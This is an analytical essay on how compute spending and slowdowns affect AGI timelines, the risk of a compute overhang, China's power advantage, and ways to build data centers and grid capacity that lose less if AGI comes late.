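The date of AGI depends partly on how much companies spend trying to reach it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive progress, and estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued until 2030, companies could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computing as today. If AGI fails to appear by 2028 and disappointed investors cut spending, computing will grow more slowly and AGI will come later still.

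AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that better AI also brings the next advance closer, because it earns revenue, attracts investors and researchers, and speeds up research.

### How much a slowdown in computing would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using METR's "time horizon". An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

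In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which take computing *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

A larger *λ* means extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. The time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates until 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that the two growth rates are proportional. If computing's growth rate halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

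They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50 percent success | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50 percent success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Month-long tasks, 80 percent success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because AI has more of the distance left to cover when the slowdown begins.

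An "AI winter" like Patel and Dean's, with investment growing only 5 percent a year, would cause a much longer delay. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates imply that the time horizon doubles about 0.885 times each time computing doubles. If computing quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months. In the winter, if a dollar buys 35 percent more computing each year, computing would grow 42 percent a year and the time horizon would double every 27 months. Going from one-day tasks to four-year tasks requires ten doublings, which would take 22 years in the winter instead of less than six.

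The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. As predicted, the time horizon rose with computing in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, but the line flattened slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

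The model also assumes that computing, rather than researchers' labor, limits progress in algorithms. Counting human researchers makes little difference, since halving computing's growth rate then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so fast that progress accelerates without more chips.

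### Longer waits for larger clusters

Computing may grow more slowly even if investors stay enthusiastic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about six months. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and at around $300 billion the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors who want to see a return before paying for the next step must therefore wait longer each time.

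In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing and was more than doubling it each year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected 2035 after accounting for the longer waits. It acknowledged that the effect of these waits might be only half as strong, and that companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by devoting a bigger share of their chips to them.

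The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. Patel and Dean expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined 3 GW or so in 2025, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects them to have more than 10 GW at the end of 2026. But he expects growth in worldwide capacity, measured in gigawatts, to slow from about 60 percent in 2027 to less than 50 percent in 2029.

### Faster progress in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected slower growth in computing and staff to hold back progress, before counting any help from AI. That help now looks much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

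*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why doubling the rate of AI progress would be a large effect. Progress comes from both computing and algorithms, so if computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses the figure is now about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

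OpenAI's data also show an acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

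Both accelerations have other possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures.

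However, time horizons have also grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts. If computing grows fivefold a year, the model predicts that time horizons will grow about fourfold a year, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts their growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026.

### Whether algorithms could improve without more chips

A fall in investment will delay AGI less if AI researchers can keep improving algorithms on the chips they already have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year at a fixed, small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects broader estimates of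 three- to fourfold a year.

Some of the difference may come from improvements that work better in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress could amount to only a 20-fold gain at very small scales, but more than 3,000-fold for large models. A company that stopped adding computing power would therefore get less from its new ideas. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects the loss to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much.

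Fixed computing also limits how many experiments researchers can run. In Cotra's simple model, a company that halves its computing for experiments finds improvements about 29 percent more slowly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which even unlimited AI labor speeds up software progress only about 30 times if computing stays fixed. Progress could still be very fast at that limit, but a company in a slump might not get near it, because running its AI researchers also takes chips.

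The 2026 evidence makes a computing slowdown look less important for AGI in the next two or three years. That evidence is less relevant to AGI in the 2040s, because AI that kept accelerating its own development would probably have reached AGI well before then. If AGI is decades late, the acceleration has probably faded, which makes the delays in Whitfill and colleagues' model more credible.

### Would a late breakthrough be more abrupt?

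A compute overhang is computing capacity that exists before anyone has the methods to exploit it. Like GATE, Open Philanthropy measures progress by "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the software, so a software breakthrough increases it more when there are more chips. Suppose companies build hundreds of gigawatts of capacity expecting AGI in 2028, but researchers don't find the missing idea until 2040. The companies could then train and run AGI on an enormous scale almost at once, leaving governments and employers little time to adapt.

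*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* supports part of this argument. In its simple model, more investment can greatly increase the maximum speed of the transition, partly because companies can run more AI researchers from the start.

But very few of the chips from 2028 would be useful in 2040. Even by 2034, new chips might do 64 times as much work per watt. If the industry had collapsed in the meantime, there would be no large stock of modern chips when the breakthrough came.

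The powered sites would remain, and they would speed up the transition because an owner can fill one with chips in about five months instead of spending two years building from scratch. The supply of chips would then limit how fast the sites fill. If 50 GW of sites were empty and factories could make 25 GW of chips a year, refilling the sites would take two years. Chip makers could go faster by shifting capacity from phones and computers to AI chips, since Nvidia used only about a fifth of the leading manufacturer's capacity in 2025, according to Patel and Dean.

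The largest overhang would come from data centers that stayed busy until AGI arrived. If ordinary AI sells well until 2040, owners will keep replacing their chips, and companies can switch those chips from serving customers to training and running AGI. Anthropic trained its Mythos model on less than 200 MW while it had gigawatts available, so it could have given that run about ten times as much computing power by interrupting other work. Contracts with customers would slow the switch, but it would require no new construction.

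How suddenly AGI arrives also depends on why it was late. If AGI needed far more computing than people expected, companies would approach it gradually as they added chips. If it needed a missing idea, they might already have more than enough computing when the idea arrived. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long AI would take to go from doing 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to doing all of them. It gives a 40 percent chance that this would take less than a year if AGI needed about 10<sup>31</sup> calculations using 2020 algorithms. The paper's main estimate of the requirement is 100,000 times larger, which implies a significantly slower transition.

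Companies may not be able to use their chips well immediately, even if they have enough. AI Impacts contrasts a lab that catches up after a pause with one that merely resumes its old rate of progress, and expects something in between. A lab learns from each training run how to do a larger one, so skipping several sizes could waste much of the computing. OpenAI may be an example of catching up. If gw is right, its models' loss fell quickly in 2026 because it already had the chips when it fixed its training methods. The catch-up still took at least five months.

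### The argument for using capacity early

Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion and argued for advancing AI as fast as possible. They reason that if the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of powerful copies, and people have time to adapt to each improvement. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* describes this argument and rejects it, partly because nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe.

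The argument is strongest if the supply of chips is fixed. But companies have responded to progress in AI by building many more chips and power plants, so racing ahead enlarges the stock that a later breakthrough could use. Keeping chips busy doesn't remove the overhang either, because their owners can reassign them to other work.

Building early could still make the transition more gradual if it makes AGI arrive sooner, because companies would then reach AGI with fewer and weaker chips than they would have in 2040. But if AGI comes late anyway, this benefit is lost and the extra sites and power plants will still be there.

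### China's advantage in a long race

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean ask why China would not win a race that lasted beyond 2030. China can make a terawatt of solar panels a year, compared with about 20 GW in the United States. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its generation has been growing more than ten times as fast. It also leads in transformers and other grid equipment, and its state grid company could build power where AI companies need it.

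American export controls are the main reply. They limit the chips and chip-making machines that Chinese companies can buy, and China cannot use this power for AI without chips. When Patel and Dean wrote in 2025, SemiAnalysis expected China to ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it lacked advanced memory.

Patel and Dean think the controls might work until 2028, or until the end of the decade if China cannot make the most advanced chip-printing machines. They expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. Since they assume chips last only three years, they wonder whether the race starts over with each generation. If so, an American lead in chips in 2028 would matter little in 2035.

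Cheap power can make up for a small gap in chip quality. If Chinese chips are one generation behind and do a quarter as much work per watt, China needs four gigawatts for every gigawatt the US uses. Power generation is only about 7 percent of an AI campus's cost, so China could afford the extra power if it could make enough chips. At three generations behind, it would need 64 gigawatts for every American gigawatt, and adding power would no longer be practical.

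American overbuilding would reduce China's advantage somewhat, because power lines and substations built for 2028 could serve several later generations of chips. Companies would also keep their customers, staff and methods, so the race would not start over completely. But Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe. A country with plenty of its own power and chips would be well placed to use it.

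### Whether invested companies resist limits

Companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers have a reason to oppose limits on AI, but two of the most heavily committed, OpenAI and Anthropic, have so far publicly supported some. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss data and offering to work on shared measures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that common limits would be very wise.

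These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do if a limit cost them money. Pachocki's proposal would restrict new base models, but companies could still sell existing ones, improve them through later stages of training, and finish building data centers.

The size of the buildout matters even if companies agree to limit pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms they were not allowed to use. If a company later broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, progress could catch up very quickly. More data centers built in the meantime would make the jump larger. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because the extra time could outweigh the harm from faster progress later, and because companies might lift the limits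 gradually or never.

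## Ways of building that lose less if AGI is late

Builders can decide what to build without knowing when AGI will come. Some projects pay for themselves no matter when it comes, and builders can split many others into a cheap early part and an expensive later one.

### No-regret investments and options

A no-regret investment pays for itself whether AGI comes early, late or never. Putting better wires on a crowded power line between two cities usually qualifies, because households and factories will use the extra capacity if data centers don't. An option costs money now and keeps a later choice open. For example, a developer might pay a farmer for the right to buy a field within three years. If the data center never goes ahead, the developer loses the payment.

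If a company can't get its money back after building, then building today gives up the option to wait for better information. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that this option has value, so a project can be profitable on average and still be worth postponing.

Suppose a developer can build a one-gigawatt campus in two years, and will know in one year whether demand is strong or weak, with even odds of each. If demand is strong, the campus makes $17 billion a year in profit, like Amodei's typical AI company, for the four years its chips last. If demand is weak, it stands idle and wastes $24 billion. The developer could instead spend $1 billion now on land, permits and a substation, and commit to buildings, chips and generation only if demand is strong. If construction then took sixteen months, as it did for the first building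 at Abilene, the campus would open about four months later than one started in full today.

| Choice today | If demand is strong | If demand is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything | +$68 billion | −$24 billion | +$22 billion |
| Do nothing for a year, then decide | +$51 billion | $0 | +$25.5 billion |
| Prepare the site, then decide | +$62.3 billion | −$1 billion | +$30.7 billion |

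Building everything now makes money on average but is the worst of the three choices. It becomes the best only if the chance of strong demand is above about 80 percent. The $1 billion is a guess, but a reasonable one, since SpaceX's figures for Arizona come to $600 million of grid upgrades per gigawatt. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* puts the full cost of a data center at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt in 2026, more than the $44 billion used here, which would make an idle campus even more expensive. Waiting helps only if the developer learns something significant about demand during the year, as the example assumes.

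### Building in blocks

A developer who builds a campus in blocks can decide before each one whether to continue. Abilene's eight buildings opened over about thirteen months and cost $31.2 billion, an average of $3.9 billion each. If demand had failed after the first four, stopping there could have saved up to $15.6 billion. The developer still has to pay for a substation big enough for the whole campus, and suppliers may charge more for small or uncertain orders.

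Building in blocks saves money only if the contracts allow the developer to stop building. Utility tariffs with high minimum payments, like AEP Ohio's, can make stopping expensive. A developer who wants to be able to stop has to contract for less power at first and risk a long wait for the rest.

### Data centers that draw less at peak times

Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so much of that capacity is unused the rest of the year. A data center that cuts its power use during peak hours can run on the spare capacity at other times. The utility then needs fewer new plants, so fewer could be stranded if AGI is late.

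Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, estimated how much new demand would fit this way. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions, which together have 95 percent of the country's peak demand. To the demand *D* in each hour they added a constant new load *L*. Whenever the total exceeded the highest peak on record for that season, *P*, the new load had to give up the difference. The share of its yearly energy that it gives up is:

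Σ max(0, *D* + *L* − *P*) / (8,760 × *L*)

They then looked for the largest load that would stay within a chosen limit, averaged over the nine years.

| Share of yearly energy given up | Room for new load | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

The 0.25 percent is a share of energy, not of time. A complete shutdown of 22 hours would cut the same amount of energy, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours, during which the data center uses about a quarter less power on average. In nearly 90 percent of those hours, it still has at least half its power.

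*Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*, a 2026 paper on how sites could schedule their jobs, notes that such a deal is attractive only if cutting power is cheap for the data center. It would be cheap for Amodei's typical company. A gigawatt brings in $25.5 billion a year, so losing 0.25 percent of that to power cuts would cost $64 million. Opening one month sooner earns $1.4 billion in profit, enough to pay for 22 years of cuts.

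Norris and colleagues warn that their totals are not an accurate estimate of what utilities could connect, because they left out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start. They also left out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond the record peak, and including those would raise the totals.

The most detailed criticism comes from Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* models American power plants as they were in 2024 and places new data centers wherever the grid can best take them. Like the Duke study, it finds that 50 GW of data centers would fit if they gave up less than 0.1 percent of their energy. But in 14 of 16 regions, they would have to cut their draw by more than 90 percent in at least one hour. One working AI data center has cut its draw by 25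 percent for three hours. To cut much more, a site has to shut down or run on its own generators, which may be as hard to buy as the power plants the utility avoided building.

Location is a bigger problem. Developers plan about 13 GW of new data centers by 2030 in the region that includes Virginia, where less than 4 GW would be built under the model. With no new plants, those data centers would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Google, Nvidia and other companies launched an alliance in September 2026 that says flexible operation could fit about 100 GW on the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues think about half of that is practical, even with ideal siting. They call their results upper bounds, but they assume that no region had any spare capacity in 2024, which would make the results too low for any region that did.

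Flexible data centers could spare utilities a lot of construction. Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, modeled PJM's grid with data centers that could move half of their load to another time or place and interrupt another fifth. By 2038 PJM would need 44 GW less gas capacity, saving $88 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. But without a limit on carbon, emissions would be 33 percent higher, because old coal plants would run in place of the new gas plants. If AGI is late, utilities may still be better off with the old coal plants, since they can close them more easily than gas plants they have just paid for.

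Regulators have not settled the terms for connecting large customers to the grid. In June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for these customers. PJM wanted the right to cut off new data centers first if they had not brought matching generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A month later PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

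### Power plants and sites with a second user

Generators that fit on a truck can be moved to another site if their first customer no longer needs them, though they are less fuel-efficient than a large plant. An owner can also plan a second use for them on the same site. Norris and colleagues describe a service that powers a data center with on-site gas until the utility connects it, then keeps the generators as backup. Those generators could also power a flexible data center when it has to leave the grid.

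A substation keeps more of its value if a factory, a port or another data center nearby would want the power. Such sites often cost more and may have less spare grid capacity. Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a proposal to change how developers choose sites. They now pick a site, then wait years to learn whether the grid can serve it. If planners tested locations first, they could also check who else might use the connection.

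New transmission lines are worth building even if AGI comes late, as long as they join regions that already need more power. The value of a line that ends at one remote campus depends on that campus being used. Faster permits cost the government little and let developers build without obliging them to. But approving projects with too little review can harm neighbors and wildlife.

Clean firm power, meaning low-carbon plants that can run at any hour, avoids decades of emissions. It suits a late AGI because most new reactors and geothermal plants will not open until the 2030s. But the latest American reactors cost about $16,000 per kilowatt, eight times as much as a gas plant, so few companies will build one without a buyer who commits to decades of purchases. Microsoft could keep that commitment if AGI were late, but a company that still loses money might not. *A New Deal for Clean Firm Power*,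 from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes contracts that begin with whatever firm power is available soonest and commit the supplier to zero-carbon operation later. A buyer should want such a contract to include a fixed date and a penalty, because otherwise the supplier may never make the switch.

### Terms for public money

In *Bubble or Nothing* (2025), Advait Arun of the think tank Center for Public Enterprise urges governments to plan how they would buy power equipment from failed data center projects and put it to other uses. In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (2025), MacCarthy supports the idea and would also make developers pay nonrefundable connection fees and post performance bonds. The fees and bonds would protect the public whenever AGI arrives, although the past year has disproved MacCarthy's view that AI models had nearly stopped improving.

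A government that buys failed projects has to avoid paying too much. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would limit the price to the value of physical assets and proven intellectual property. That may still be too generous if officials value the assets at their original cost. A fairer limit is what another buyer would pay, which can be much lower. Duke Energy's surplus gas plants sold for about a fifth of their original cost or less.

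Arun has since become less worried about the largest companies. He told Hughes (*Data center financing*, 2026) that Meta's guarantees for its Louisiana campus had removed much of the refinancing risk there, but that companies such as CoreWeave remained fragile. If he is right, the failed projects for sale would mostly belong to neoclouds and small developers.

Repayment terms can also limit what taxpayers lose. In the earlier example of a guaranteed $27 billion chip loan, taxpayers owed at least $12 billion because the borrower failed after two years without repaying anything. If the borrower had been required to repay the loan evenly over the chips' four-year life, it would still have owed $13.5 billion when it failed. The chips might have been worth $15 billion then, so taxpayers might have lost nothing. But if AGI were late and many owners were selling, the chips might sell for far less,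 so even a well-designed guarantee is safer for transformers than for chips.

Any promise of public money can encourage companies to build too much. Scherer argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that a rescue would make other people absorb the losses from the companies' gamble. Buying a substation after its owners have lost their money mostly avoids this problem, because the owners gain nothing from the sale.

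### Whether safeguards cost speed

People who expect AGI soon object that these measures take time, and that a company or country that falls behind could lose far more than it saves. This is a good objection to some of the measures, but others speed up construction or don't affect how long it takes.

Flexible grid connections can save years. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) studied six possible sites in the PJM region and found that a 500 MW data center could be fully running in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual, if it accepted occasional cuts in grid power and bought its own generating capacity. The grid would supply it for more than 99 percent of hours. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, and the result depends on utilities offering such terms. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish,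 2026) reports that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines in June.

Collateral, exit fees and performance bonds cost money but need not delay construction. Advance permits and prepared sites save time.

The measures that do cause delay are waiting to order chips and choosing a cleaner power source that opens later. In the campus example, the longest delay worth accepting depends on the chance of strong demand, which here means early AGI.

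| Chance of strong demand | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 16 months |
| 65% | 9 months |
| 90% | 2 months |

Someone whose estimate is 65 percent, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, should therefore still accept the four-month delay from preparing a site first. That changes if rivals buy all the chips in the meantime, or if a lead of a few months decides who controls AGI. A company that believes either has good reason to order early, but it would still gain from flexible connections and generators it can resell.

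### The main requests against four arrival dates

The table applies this reasoning to companies' and governments' requests. "Yes" means the request as it stands is worthwhile for the country, "If changed" means it is worthwhile with the change in the last column, and "No" means it isn't worthwhile. The marks are judgments, and they assume that ordinary AI demand keeps growing, but more slowly than builders plan. Someone unsure of the date can weight each column by its probability.

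| Request | By 2030 | Mid-2030s | 2040s | Never | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW for AI by 2028 | Yes | If changed | If changed | If changed | Build the half for everyday use, and add the training half in blocks |
| 100 GW of new power a year | Yes | If changed | No | No | Tie the target to signed contracts; 15 years at this rate would more than double today's capacity |
| Grid expansion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The grid is old and short of lines, and other customers can use them |
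| Permitting reform | Yes | If changed | If changed | If changed | Keep the merged and advance reviews, but drop the emergency powers |
| Gas for dedicated campuses | Yes | If changed | No | No | Use movable or grid-connected units; a long wait leaves time for cleaner power |
| Federal sites | Yes | If changed | If changed | If changed | Require a grid connection and money set aside for decommissioning |
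| Public guarantees | If changed | If changed | If changed | If changed | Cover transformer factories and shared lines, not chips |
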